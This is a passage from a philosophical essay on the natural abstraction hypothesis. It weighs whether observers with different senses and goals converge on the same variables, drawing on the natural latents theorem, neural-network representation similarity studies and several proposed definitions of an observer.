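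The law of motion may offer a way to choose the vocabulary. The law is local when written in terms of ordinary fields, meaning that what happens at each point depends directly only on conditions right next to it. In most scrambled vocabularies, it would not be local. The 1989 paper called it "an interesting question" whether locality explains why averages over small volumes decohere so reliably. If it does, a defender could justify the familiar variables without mentioning observers, but would still have to show that no other vocabulary makes the law equally local.

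## Do observers with different senses and goals arrive at the same variables?

Nobody can yet search other realms for observers, but a defender of natural abstractions can make a more modest claim about the familiar world. Even if an observer's variables depend on its senses and perhaps its goals, as Soto said and Wentworth accepted, observers with different senses and goals might still arrive at roughly the same variables. If so, the choice of observer would hardly matter. This claim is easier to test than most others in the dispute, because researchers can build learning systems with different inputs and tasks and look inside them.

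### Two cameras and a board of 36 squares

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood argues that when two systems use the same abstractions, they do so almost entirely because the systems are alike. His first example is a pair of systems with identical goals that explore the same surroundings, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one. Only the first may form a concept of blue. Harwood expects defenders to attribute this difference to the camera rather than to a flaw in the hypothesis. But he suspects that the same kind of example can be built for every abstraction, because someone could always design senses that would prevent a system from forming it.

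In his second example, the observers have the same senses but different goals. A board has six rows of six squares, each black or white. A player sees the whole board, moves a cursor one square at a time and can flip the colour of the square under it. The board resets at random after each game. Player A scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. Player B scores a point for every white square on the outer rim and every black square in the four-by-four block in the middle. Either player could store a separate instruction for each square if it had plenty of memory. With little memory, A does better to sort the squares into "top" and "bottom", and B into "rim" and "middle".

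The board example is the more serious one because A and B have rival concepts, and each is right to prefer its own. The black-and-white system merely lacks a concept that the other system has.

Harwood concludes that two systems will agree only if they have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals. He worries that the hypothesis then comes close to saying that systems agree when they "are exactly the same in every respect", which he calls the Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis. He also doubts that people's ability to learn the concepts of other species helps the hypothesis. Honeybees dance to tell other bees about flowers 40 metres away, and people have worked out what the dance means, but only because some people set out to understand bees and spent years on it.

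### Instruments and goals learned late

In the comments on Harwood's post, Wentworth agreed that systems need mostly the same surroundings to converge, but not that they need similar senses. People can't see infrared, ultraviolet or radio waves, yet all three became useful abstractions for us as our capabilities grew. Wentworth expects that the more two observers' senses differ, the more capable they must be before they converge.

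An instrument connects a variable outside an observer's accessible set to one inside it. In 1800 the astronomer William Herschel put a thermometer just beyond the red end of a spectrum and found that it warmed up. He couldn't see the infrared light, but it heated the mercury, and he could see how high the mercury stood. Soto accepted that observers who have learned to use instruments will keep enlarging their accessible sets, and that these sets should become fairly similar. He still wanted a quantitative reason to think that their different starting points would stop mattering.

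People sometimes manage this without instruments. Another commenter pointed to Tadoma, a method by which deafblind people follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face. They pick up by touch the same words that other people hear.

However, instruments also weaken Wentworth's earlier point that people don't get to pick which macrostates to track. The better an observer's instruments, the less S rules out. If an observer with very good instruments still tracks pressure, there must be a reason other than limited access.

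Wentworth answered that pressure is useful for a wide range of goals. He asked Soto to imagine a board game or video game whose players learn the winning condition only late in play. Until then, it still makes sense to gather resources and information and to build general-purpose tools, since these will probably help whatever the condition is. Wentworth argued that an observer with such goals benefits from tracking many abstractions and from being able to pick up new ones when needed. He thinks people have this ability, so even if an AI system developed a goal about "molecular squiggles", a person who focused on them could understand the concept.

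Harwood's board is a good test of this argument. It has 2³⁶ possible target pictures, or about 69 billion. Suppose both players explore the board before learning their targets, which could be any of these pictures. Both should learn how to move the cursor and flip a chosen square, and both should keep all 36 squares distinct. Learning their targets late does make them agree, but on a complete description of the board rather than a summary. So Wentworth's argument leads to shared *abstractions* only if the world itself discards most of the detail, as collisions do in a gas, and nothing on the board does this.

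### Cheap, correct and discrete

Wentworth has a further argument that covers goals known from the start. A system can reason at the level of microstates, which gives correct answers but takes an enormous amount of computation. It can also use concepts that don't fit the world, which takes little computation but gives wrong answers. He holds that a system has to use natural abstractions to get correct answers with little computation. It may still use only some of them, or be wrong about some things.

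Wentworth isn't troubled by the two cameras because, in his view, every environment has a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions, and a weak or narrow agent uses some subset of them. Agents with similar senses or goals will tend to use similar subsets. The hypothesis still predicts that weak agents won't use concepts that shade continuously into one another. The colour and black-and-white systems fit this view easily, but the players on the board don't obviously fit it, because "top" and "rim" are two of billions of equally workable ways to sort the squares.

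Harwood's list of conditions could make the hypothesis impossible to refute, but Wentworth said that a lack of convergence among systems with different pressures, constraints or goals is "one of the most canonical things" that would falsify it. He added that the pressures and goals must reward general-purpose capabilities and the systems must achieve them.

That proviso could make the hypothesis unfalsifiable, because Wentworth also said that full generality *requires* being able to use nearly all the natural abstractions. If capability were defined that way, any system that failed to converge would count as not capable enough. A fair test therefore has to measure capability without looking at which concepts a system uses, for example by its performance on a broad set of tasks.

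### What the natural latents theorem guarantees

Wentworth and Lorell prove that when Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observables, a natural latent of Alice's is a function of Bob's hidden variable. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, each is a function of the other, so they are the same variable under different labels. This is the right standard for "the same variables" because two observers can track different quantities and still have the same information, as when one tracks the pressure and volume of a fixed amount of gas and the other tracks its temperature and volume.

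Small failures of the mediation and redundancy conditions weaken the theorem's conclusion only slightly. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. Unless the coin is nearly fair, both batches will give the same answer. On average, someone who has seen the second batch has only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer from the first. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that answer.

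But Wentworth and Lorell point out that a natural latent doesn't always exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be read from either observable alone and the observables are independent once we know that quantity. Suppose two weather stations each report rain on half of all days and agree with each other on 75 per cent of days. Only a constant can be read with certainty from either station alone, and a constant doesn't explain why they usually agree. Alice might treat the first station's report as the underlying weather, and Bob the second's. Both choices account for the agreement, but someone who knows Bob's variable still has 0.81 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, out of a possible 1.

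Both cameras record brightness, so if the two systems make the same predictions about patterns of brightness, the theorem implies that any natural latent in those patterns will translate between them. The theorem does not cover "blue", because blue is not in the data they share. Instruments help by giving two observers more data in common.

The theorem doesn't involve goals, since it assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the predictions. It shows that Bob could calculate Alice's variable from his own, not that he will use it. Wentworth and Lorell say that convergence wasn't their main focus, but they suggest two reasons to expect it. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the connection between the observables, so a system with limited capacity that predicts one from the other should tend to carry it. It is also the largest variable that each observable reveals by itself,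 which suits a system that can't rely on any single input. Both reasons are plausible, but they apply only when a natural latent exists.

### Players as part of the board

On Harwood's board, no interesting natural latent exists at the start of a game. The colours are random, so no square carries any information about another, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the players to arrive at the same variables. Their concepts come entirely from the scoring rules.

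One commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* replied that this depends on what we count as part of nature. If nature is only the board, then "top", "bottom", "rim" and "middle" are unnatural. But an embedded player is part of nature too, so once A is playing, the division into top and bottom is a fact about the world that anyone watching would need to know to predict what happens next. If A and B play on the same board, each has to predict the other, so a sufficiently capable A should learn B's concepts as well as its own. The commenter offered this as a counterexample to Harwood's claim that systems need similar goals to converge.

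The comment is right, and the natural latents theorem makes it more precise. A and B want different colours on exactly half the board, namely the ten rim squares in the top half and the eight middle squares in the bottom half. An observer who finds a finished board and knows that one of the two played it perfectly, but not which, can identify the player from any one of those 18 squares. Once the observer knows the player, no square gives further information about another. The player's identity is therefore a perfect natural latent on the finished board, which had no natural latent before anyone played.

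This is a small example of the embedded-observer reply, and it does make players with different goals converge. But it would work equally well for any of the 69 billion target pictures, since adding a player who wants a random-looking picture makes that picture natural too. The argument shows that observers who share a world have reason to learn each other's concepts, but not that they would have developed the same concepts separately. The commenter conceded much the same about the honeybees, whose dance is a natural abstraction for anyone trying to understand bees, but "in a trivial way".

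### One map, seven tasks

Alex Altair, who discussed these questions with Harwood, suggested treating convergence as a matter of degree. Small differences in goals should produce small differences in abstractions, and only extremely different goals should produce very different ones. Testing this requires measuring how similar two systems' concepts are. Researchers now do this for neural networks, which turn each input into a list of numbers called a representation.

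Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, comes closest to directly testing Harwood's view against Wentworth's. The world in this experiment is the locations of 5,075 real cities. The networks are given only code numbers for the cities and the answers to questions about them, such as how far apart two cities are or whether the lines joining two pairs of cities cross. Park defined seven such tasks and trained separate networks, each on one or more of them.

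Results from networks trained on a single task mostly supported Harwood. The network trained on distances arranged the cities in thread-like structures, the one trained on angles spread them over a sheet, and the one trained on compass directions broke them into clusters. They all had the same architecture and did well on their own tasks.

Networks trained on two tasks supported Wentworth's view. Park compared networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how closely two networks match in how similar they make each pair of cities. Networks trained on two tasks were much more alike than those trained on one, even when they had no task in common. Their average score was about 0.85, and adding a third task raised it little in most of the layers measured. A network trained on all seven tasks arranged the cities in a recognisable map of the world.

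This is impressive evidence that a variety of goals leads networks to converge on the same variables. It doesn't show that the structure of the world leads to those variables, because all seven tasks are calculations from the same two coordinates. The code numbers contain no geographic information, so if Park had shuffled the cities' locations before working out the answers, the networks would presumably have converged on the shuffled map. Berke and colleagues' simulation of perception had the same limitation.

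Park also tested whether the network trained on all seven tasks could learn about new places, by adding 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. The network could use the cities fairly well in the other tasks when it learned about them mainly through questions about angles, but only for distances when it learned about them mainly through distances. So even a network with a good map doesn't always add new information to it, which is a reason for caution about Wentworth's claim that general agents can pick up any natural abstraction as they need it.

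Systems with the same senses and goal can also arrive at different variables if their learning objectives differ. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks to navigate the same maze. The networks had the same inputs, goal and architecture up to the final layer, but one learned to estimate how much reward each move would eventually bring, while the other mainly learned which move to make. The first came to represent two positions similarly if the rest of the maze was equivalent from both, apart from a change of directions. The second grouped positions that called for the same next move.

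The two partitions differ greatly, since only 5 per cent of the pairs of positions that share a best move are also equivalent in the first sense. A third network, which estimated rewards like the first but gathered its experience like the second, grouped positions as the first did. The difference therefore seems to come from the learning objective.

Wentworth could fairly reply that navigating one maze doesn't require general capability. Halvagal and colleagues also found that, in selected Atari games, methods whose representations reflected the environment's structure transferred better to new tasks. That fits his view that systems with broader goals do better with concepts that follow the world more closely. But it also means that two systems with the same senses and the same goal can be equally good at a task and still divide up the world differently.

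### Pictures and captions

Tests of whether different senses lead to the same variables mostly compare networks trained on images with networks trained on text. They originated with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It predicts that networks' representations will converge on a shared model of reality as the networks grow and learn from more data, whatever kind of data they use. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that modern networks largely share their concepts.

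In the original study, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision network and the ten captions most similar to its own according to a language network, then counted the items that appeared in both lists. If the two networks were unrelated, the lists would share about 0.1 items on average. They shared far more than that, and the overlap was greater with better language networks.

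Two groups re-examined this result in 2026. Gröger, Wen and Brbić, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when the representations are random. Long lists of numbers resemble each other by chance, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and counted only similarity above the level that remained. The correlation between CKA and the language networks' ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the count of shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks' representations are becoming more alike in which things are close together, but not in how far apart things are.

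A defender of natural abstractions could accept that. The commenter who counted the players as part of nature similarly distinguished the metre, which is an arbitrary human choice, from distance, which isn't. Cultures that measured in cubits or yards still agreed that trees are taller than grass.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious limit. In a collection of only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may be the only other car. Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million. The vision network could now find a car in the same pose, and the language network could find a caption about the same model of car, so each found a better match but they no longer agreed. The average number of neighbours they shared fell from 1.35 in ten to 0.08. Pairs of vision networks, and pairs of language networks, still shared between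 3.5 and 6.2 in ten.

The overlap was stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest one per cent of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. So image and text networks agree about broad categories but organise the detail within them differently. Longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words, which suggests that the remaining gap isn't due only to missing description. Koepke and colleagues compare the networks to animals with different *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as each species perceives it.

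This counts more against the Platonic hypothesis than against Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which requires only that different minds share low-dimensional summaries. In one of Koepke and colleagues' tests, agreement between image and text networks was highest, at 0.75, when they kept only the three strongest directions in each representation. It fell to 0.55 when they included the rest. Wentworth would expect roughly this pattern from weak agents, with a few dimensions shared and many not.

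Other results fit less well with Wentworth's expectation that convergence increases with capability. When Koepke and colleagues tested newer language networks, better scores on reasoning tests no longer went with closer agreement with vision. They held the vision network fixed, which may have limited how far agreement could rise. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models were more similar (CKA of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and shared statistics of language. Harwood had said the same about minds in general. But the untrained models receive the same text as input, so some of their similarity may come from the text rather than the architecture.

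### Does the agreement come from people?

Networks trained on images and text learn from data that people made. People took the photographs, usually at about eye level and of things that interested them, with cameras that record three colours because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor. People also wrote the captions. If such networks agree about dogs and cars, it may be because people divided the world into dogs and cars before either network saw any data. Koepke and colleagues say that one would expect broad agreement from overlapping data on the internet. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a review, makes the related point that if networks mainly reflect their data, then in studying them we may really be studying the data.

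This objection seems right about photographs and captions. To avoid it, researchers need data about things that people don't normally see, from instruments that differ from human senses, and astronomers have plenty of such data.

Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Platonic Universe*, gave networks images of the same galaxies from an optical telescope on the ground and an infrared telescope in space, as well as spectra, which record how much light a galaxy gives off at each wavelength. They also measured how well the networks' representations revealed a galaxy's mass, distance (from its redshift) and rate of star formation. In networks that did better on these tests, representations of data from different instruments also matched more closely in which galaxies were similar. This held even between images and spectra, which share almost no simple statistical features. The match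 in the representations' overall geometry showed no such clear pattern.

These results are the best evidence here for convergence across different senses, but they don't fully answer the objection. Almost all the networks had learned from ordinary pictures or text rather than galaxies. Borrell and colleagues also converted the telescopes' images into three-colour pictures, the kind the networks normally take as input. Two telescopes that feed the same network may therefore be closer to one observer using two instruments than to two kinds of observer.

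In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) then asked whether networks that agree about neighbours also represent physical quantities in the same way. They studied 36 networks and found significant agreement about neighbours in all 139 comparisons between telescopes. Next they fitted a simple formula that predicts a galaxy's redshift from the representation of its image from one telescope, and applied it unchanged to the other telescope's images. They scored the formula by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. The mean score within one telescope was 0.503, but every score across telescopes was negative, with a median of −1.43.

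The telescopes could still share a variable despite the negative score. Suppose someone reads a Fahrenheit thermometer as if it were in Celsius, in a place where the temperature averages 15 degrees Celsius and typically varies by 8 degrees. Their R² would be about −30, although the two scales carry exactly the same information. The natural latents theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but observers may still need it. The telescope result shows that two observers can agree closely about which things are alike and still be unable to use each other's measurements until someone works out the translation.

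Duraphe and colleagues also found that most of the agreement about neighbours remained after they removed the effects of brightness, colour and redshift, which is harder for a defender to explain. Borrell and colleagues had found that removing the directions linked to mass, redshift and star formation reduced agreement in all 21 pairs of networks they tested, so these quantities account for some of the agreement. But much of what the networks share must be something else, and it isn't clear what. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, warns that without a better account of what a representation is about, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a shared picture of reality.

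A theoretical result also suggests caution about similarity scores, whether high or low. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) showed that two simple networks can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with similar representations. This freedom shrinks if a network has to keep working when its internal settings are slightly disturbed, as any observer made of unreliable parts must. But the representations it then has to use are specific to its task, so this pressure would not by itself lead observers with different goals to the same representations.

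*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends the test to the scale of atoms by comparing 59 networks that work with molecules, materials or proteins. Some receive the three-dimensional positions of atoms, and others a line of text that lists the atoms and bonds. Their representations were clearly similar, scoring higher than the best published results for images and text. Networks that predicted the energy of materials more accurately also had representations closer to those of the most accurate network. Different networks used about the same number of independent dimensions for the same set of structures, roughly five for small molecules and eight to ten for more varied structures.

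One network, MACE-OFF, did not fit the trend. It predicted the energies of small molecules very well, but its representations were unlike those of the other good networks. Edamadaka and colleagues argue that it had learned a solution that doesn't generalise, and point out that one of those other networks did much better on a broader set of molecules. Performance on that broader set is the independent measure of capability that Wentworth's proviso requires, and in this case it supports him.

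Agreement wasn't always a sign of knowledge, though. Edamadaka and colleagues took networks trained on materials and tested them on large molecules unlike anything in their training data. Nearly all of them performed poorly, yet their representations contained almost the same information, because they were all missing the same things. On familiar materials, a network's training data affected its representations more than its architecture did, so networks trained on different data still differed.

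These networks rely on chemists' concepts, though not on human eyesight. Every input is already a list of atoms, and many of the networks learned to predict the same quantity, energy. In the theorem's terms, chemists had supplied both the observables and the predictions. For the small molecules in the comparison, the text descriptions also contain nearly all the information in the three-dimensional positions, so the two "senses" differ less than they seem to.

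A more demanding test would use a simulated gas, where the experimenter knows every microstate. One network could receive the pressure on patches of the wall, and others fixed random mixtures of the positions and velocities of many molecules, each with a small error. All of them would have to predict various later readings, including some from sensors they had never used. If they all came to represent the energy, volume and number of molecules, that would be strong evidence for Wentworth, because neither human eyes nor human categories could explain it. If the networks with random mixtures predicted their own readings just as well from other summaries, Harwood would have the rival concepts he described, in a system much closer to a real physical one than a board of 36 squares.

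## Does defining an observer bring the choice back?

In the proposed test with a simulated gas, an experimenter would decide which networks take part and what each one senses. Outside a simulation nobody makes that decision, so the embedded-observer reply relies on physics to determine the answer. But physics determines an accessible set only for a given observer, so the reply also needs a physical account of which parts of the world are observers. If that account is written in terms of position, pressure or other familiar variables, they will look natural only because somebody put them in the account.

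Hartle's definition of an IGUS has this problem because it requires a *localized* subsystem. Other definitions are meant to be more general. A fair test of each is whether someone could apply it knowing only the microstates and the law of motion.

### A limited mind that believes it persists

In *Observer Theory*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram assumes less about the world than anyone else in this debate. He starts from the "ruliad", the combined result of every possible computation, and treats an observer as a structure inside it. He argues that the core laws of twentieth-century physics follow from the ruliad and two facts about observers like us: we can do only limited computation, and we believe that we persist through time.

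For Wolfram, observing consists mainly of "equivalencing", or treating many different states as the same. A piston does this to a gas. Each molecule that hits the piston dents its surface slightly, but the piston moves as a whole because the forces that hold it together are much stronger than the forces between it and the gas. This criterion is promising because one could in principle check from the law of motion whether a thing's parts affect one another more strongly than their surroundings affect them, but it assumes that the parts have already been specified.

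Wolfram admits that picking out observers is "seemingly circular". The elements that make up an observer change from moment to moment, so the observer persists only if something treats its successive states as the same, and that something is the observer itself. The limit on computation leads to a similar circularity. Equivalencing happens when different states evolve into the same state, but we first have to say which states count as the same. Wolfram concludes that a further assumption is needed, and he suggests one about size, that we contain enough elements for averages over them to be steady but are only a tiny part of the whole.

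None of these requirements rules out much. The moving partitions of the four-state world persist in Wolfram's sense, as long as someone treats their successive groups as one thing. A limit on computation depends on how we label states, since the right labels can reduce a long calculation to a single tick. A size requirement does exclude some patterns, such as a pattern of three atoms, which has no steady averages. But in Rovelli's box of balls, the average position is equally steady for any list of balls of the same length, so size may explain why observers average but not what they average over.

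### Information that helps a system survive

Wolfram's observer only has to believe that it persists. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, try to measure how much a system's information actually helps it to persist. They divide the world into a system and its environment, let both run for a time τ, and find the entropy of the system's state at the end. They then repeat the calculation after scrambling the correlations between the system and its environment. The value of the system's information is the difference,

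ΔV = H(system at τ, scrambled) − H(system at τ, not scrambled).

If ΔV is positive, the correlations helped the system to stay within a small range of states.

Some birds hide food in a forest and remember where. If we moved each of these birds to a random forest, its memories would be useless and it would be more likely to die within the year. Moving rocks between fields wouldn't change how many crumble. A hurricane uses energy from its surroundings, as a bird does, but if we moved one to another patch of warm ocean under cool air, it would be much the same an hour later. Birds therefore score highly, while rocks and hurricanes don't.

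The method also produces a partition of the environment, which a defender of natural abstractions needs. In one of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's models, an agent starts with about 2.3 bits of information, enough to know exactly which of five places contains food. It can reach places 2, 3 and 4 immediately, so it loses nothing if we scramble the differences between them. It only has to distinguish {1}, {2, 3, 4} and {5}, which takes 1.37 bits. This grouping follows from how the agent moves and eats, not from anyone's decision that the three middle places belong together.

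However, Kolchinsky and Wolpert list three things a scientist has to choose before the calculation can start: the division into system and environment, the timescale, and the starting probabilities. The scientist also chooses how to measure survival. Low entropy is a convenient measure because it applies to any physical system, but as they point out, a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so by this measure a person who turned into a rhinoceros would have survived. The states in the calculation may also already be macrostates, such as chemical concentrations in different places.

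They suggest replacing the three choices with a search for the division, timescale and starting probabilities that give information the highest value, which could find the agents in a physical system automatically. They leave this for future work, but the four-state world is small enough to search by hand. It cycles through 0, 1, 2 and 3. Let the "system" be whether the world is in {0,1} or {2,3}, and the "environment" whether it is in an even or an odd state. Suppose the world starts in 1 or 2, with equal odds. One step later it is in 2 or 3, so the system is certainly in {2,3} and its entropy is zero. If we scramble the correlation between system and environment, all four microstates become equally likely, and one step later the system's entropy is one bit. The information is therefore worth one bit, the maximum for a two-state system.

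This world has six divisions into a two-state system and a two-state environment. Two can reach the maximum score, and the other four score zero whatever the starting probabilities. So the search rules out most candidates without using any macroscopic variable. But it ends in a tie between {0,1} | {2,3} and {1,2} | {3,0}. If we wait two steps instead of one, all six score zero. Neither of the tied divisions does anything people would normally call observing.

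Kolchinsky and Wolpert claim only that a high score is necessary for life, not that it is sufficient. A larger world would also provide more information for the search. But a search of the real world would have to include every mathematically possible division, even those whose "systems" are scattered combinations of particles. If we considered only compact regions of space, we would again be assuming the variables we wanted to derive.

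### Where does an observer end?

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues have tried to use a statistical tool, the Markov blanket, to find the boundary between an observer and its surroundings. In a network of variables, the Markov blanket of one variable is a set of others that, once known, leaves nothing more to learn about it from the rest of the network. The set consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Judea Pearl introduced the idea in 1988 to simplify calculations, but Friston and others identify the blanket with a physical boundary, such as a cell membrane. If they are right, physics determines the observer's boundary, which Wentworth had conceded was itself an abstraction.

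Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that this confuses a model with the system it describes. One of their main examples is Friston's 2013 simulation of a "primordial soup", in which drifting particles attract or repel their neighbours until they form a clump. Friston recorded which particles affected which, labelled the eight most densely connected as internal, and worked out their blanket, which formed a layer around them like a cell membrane.

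That result is less impressive than it looks, because all the forces were short-range, so the particles that directly affected the internal ones had to be close to them. Bruineberg and colleagues also point out that Friston counted only electrochemical influences, although the particles also exerted Newtonian forces on one another, and that he assumed in advance how many clusters of particles should make up the inside. He had to choose which particles were internal before he could find the blanket, so he couldn't use the blanket to identify them.

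The blanket can also differ from what we would consider the observer's boundary. When a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, the tap activates neurons in the spine, which make the leg kick. A command from the patient's brain can activate the same neurons. If we take the brain's command as the inside, its blanket includes the hammer, because the hammer is another cause of the same effect. But nobody thinks the hammer is part of the patient or the patient's senses.

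The most important objection here is that a blanket depends on which variables the model contains. Suppose the surroundings of a cell can be in four equally likely states, the membrane copies that state, and the inside of the cell copies the membrane. Once we know the membrane's state, knowing the state of the surroundings adds no information about the inside, so the membrane is a blanket. Now suppose we model the membrane only as being in "state 1 or 2" or "state 3 or 4". Knowing the state of the surroundings then adds one bit of information about the inside, so the membrane is no longer a blanket, although nothing about the cell has changed. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses blankets to find real boundaries must first justify starting from one model rather than another, by which point the blanket contributes little.

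Seth, Korbak and Tschantz's reply, *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), objects to the sharp distinction between blankets as tools and blankets as real things, and proposes a continuum instead. This seems reasonable for cells. If a membrane screens off the inside in many different models, we have some evidence that it is a real boundary. But nearly all biologists' models describe a cell by the positions and concentrations of its molecules, and Soto asks why anyone should start with those.

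Friston's supporters sometimes add that an observer must also minimise "free energy", which roughly means keeping its sensory states close to what its model of the world predicts. Bruineberg and colleagues answer that this requirement excludes too little. Two of them had already helped to show that the spinning governor of a steam engine can count as minimising free energy, and other researchers have modelled the Earth's climate as having its own blanket.

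### Patterns that somebody could use

The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross avoid needing to find actual observers. In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), they build on Daniel Dennett's notion of a "real pattern". Roughly, a pattern is real if it describes part of the world more briefly than a list of every detail would, and if some physically possible observer could use it to predict something better than chance. On this view, the observer doesn't have to exist, so trees would have been real patterns even if no animal had ever evolved.

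This definition improves on the others in one way, because nobody has to pick an observer when the laws of physics determine which observers are possible. It also excludes any digit of a molecule's speed that no possible instrument could measure. But it counts many things as real patterns, including the total amount of gas in a box and the separate amounts of oxygen and nitrogen. A single molecule's position probably qualifies too, since in still air it changes slowly enough to predict.

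Ladyman and Ross wanted to explain what it is for something to exist, so it isn't a fault in their theory that it admits so many patterns. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the stronger claim that a few patterns stand out from all the others somebody could use. The test of brevity might help rank the patterns, but the length of a full list of details depends on the variables we write it in.

### Replacing the observer with something physics can describe

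Perhaps physicists can do without a definition of an observer. Cosmologists have had a similar argument about the anthropic principle. In Brandon Carter's 1974 version, our observations must be consistent with whatever "our presence as observers" requires. Azhar and Linnemann (2024), in *Rethinking the Anthropic Principle*, argue that this phrase has no unique interpretation in the theories to which physicists apply it. These are effective theories, which work only over a limited range of energies or lengths. The standard model of cosmology, for example, has variables for the energy density at each place and time, but none for people.

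They illustrate the difficulty with Joe, a 24-year-old from Cambridge. If Joe is the observer, one condition for his presence is that his parents met, but that shouldn't affect what anyone expects to see through a telescope. Once we remove all such conditions, the rest are about matter and energy and don't mention observers.

Azhar and Linnemann therefore replace the observer with δ, which stands for anything the theory can express that might give rise to observers. In their version of the principle, our observations must be consistent with whatever δ requires. They show that Carter had already reasoned this way. He estimated that the universe must be around ten billion years old, roughly the time a star somewhat heavier than the Sun spends burning hydrogen. If the universe were much younger, stars would not yet have made the heavier elements, and if it were much older, few stars would still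 be bright enough to sustain life. Because the calculation relies on the need for heavy elements and bright stars, it would work equally well for anything else that needs them.

A defender of natural abstractions could borrow this idea by replacing the "observer" with a physical record that stays readable for a tenth of a second at body temperature, and asking what such records can be about. The argument would then need no theory of minds or agency, and nobody would have to decide whether a thermostat is an observer. Tegmark's calculation for neurons already comes close to this approach.

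But many δs are possible. Azhar and Linnemann's examples include a low-entropy beginning, slight unevenness in the early universe, and complexity. They recommend choosing the most specific δ that the theory can express unambiguously, since a vague one restricts little. They accept that this makes their principle mildly relative to a class of observers at least somewhat like us, and that it might become empty if it had to cover totally different ones. This is awkward for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is supposed to hold for a wide range of minds. A δ based on warm, wet neurons would exclude many variables, but we would learn little from it about aliens. A δ broad enough to cover every alien might exclude almost nothing.

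Their method also takes the theory's vocabulary as given. Cosmologists can accept this because they want to know the *values* of certain variables, such as the age of the universe. Soto asks why we should use those variables in the first place.

### Taking an average

Soto himself suggested a different way to stop natural abstractions from depending on any one observer. We could call a property natural if it is a good summary *on average*, for most observers and goals. He expected "on average" to be tricky to define, and he noted that the definition wouldn't be much use if observers had very different abstractions.

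The simplest choice is to give every possible goal equal weight, but then no way of sorting the squares is favoured. On Harwood's board of 36 squares, "top and bottom" is ideal for one player and "rim and middle" for another. Averaged over all 69 billion target pictures, sorting the squares into top and bottom is exactly as useful as any other sorting into two groups of 18, because every picture that suits one sorting has a matching picture that suits the other. One sorting is more useful on average only if we give some pictures more weight than others.

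We could instead count only the observers that actually exist. The Earth has about 8 billion people and roughly 10³⁰ bacteria, so if every organism counts equally, the average observer is a bacterium, which needs to detect food molecules but not measure air pressure. Weighting species or brain cells equally would give a different answer. All of these counts are objective, but nothing in physics makes one the right choice.

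Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, discusses a bus puzzle that shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose the gaps between buses are 8 minutes and 16 minutes equally often. A passenger who arrives at a random time is twice as likely to arrive during a long gap as during a short one, so the average wait is 6 minutes 40 seconds, rather than the 6 minutes we would get by weighting the gaps equally. Finding the right weights requires knowing how passengers arrive. Burock argues that anthropic reasoning lacks this information, since no physical process picks a person at random from all the observers in the universe.

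Burock also argues that the mathematics is not specific to observers. If three people receive emeralds in one century and 5,000 in a later one, many philosophers say a person holding an emerald should be 5000/5003 confident of living in the later century. The same reasoning gives the same answer for green balls from two boxes. Burock concludes that we must either treat observers as metaphysically special or accept that we have no reason to privilege one physical pattern over another.

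That conclusion only partly applies to Soto's suggestion. Soto wasn't trying to work out which observer he was likely to be, so he didn't need a process that picks one at random. He also had a good reason to leave out green balls, since only something that makes predictions can have a use for a summary. But he would still need the weights. They stop mattering only if one summary is best for every observer, in which case he doesn't need an average.

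### When is a circle harmless?

The other response is to accept the circularity and ask whether it does any harm. *What are the Realities?* (Hartle 2021) begins with a remark by the philosopher William James that mind and world have evolved together and so are "something of a mutual fit". A defender could turn this into a joint condition on a set of variables V and a kind of observer O, requiring that O be a pattern in V and also track V. Neither has to be specified first. On Hartle's revised account, people and the variables of the quasiclassical realm satisfy this condition.

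Circular conditions can have a single solution. Suppose that x = y/2 + 1 and y = x/2 + 1. Each number depends on the other, but only x = y = 2 satisfies both equations. If the equations were x = 4 − y and y = 4 − x instead, any two numbers that add up to four would satisfy them, and somebody would have to choose a pair. The rule of the road is like the second pair of equations. People in Britain have a good reason to drive on the left because everyone else there does, and people in France have an equally good reason to drive on the right. Both customs are self-consistent, so self-consistency doesn't explain why Britain has one and France the other.

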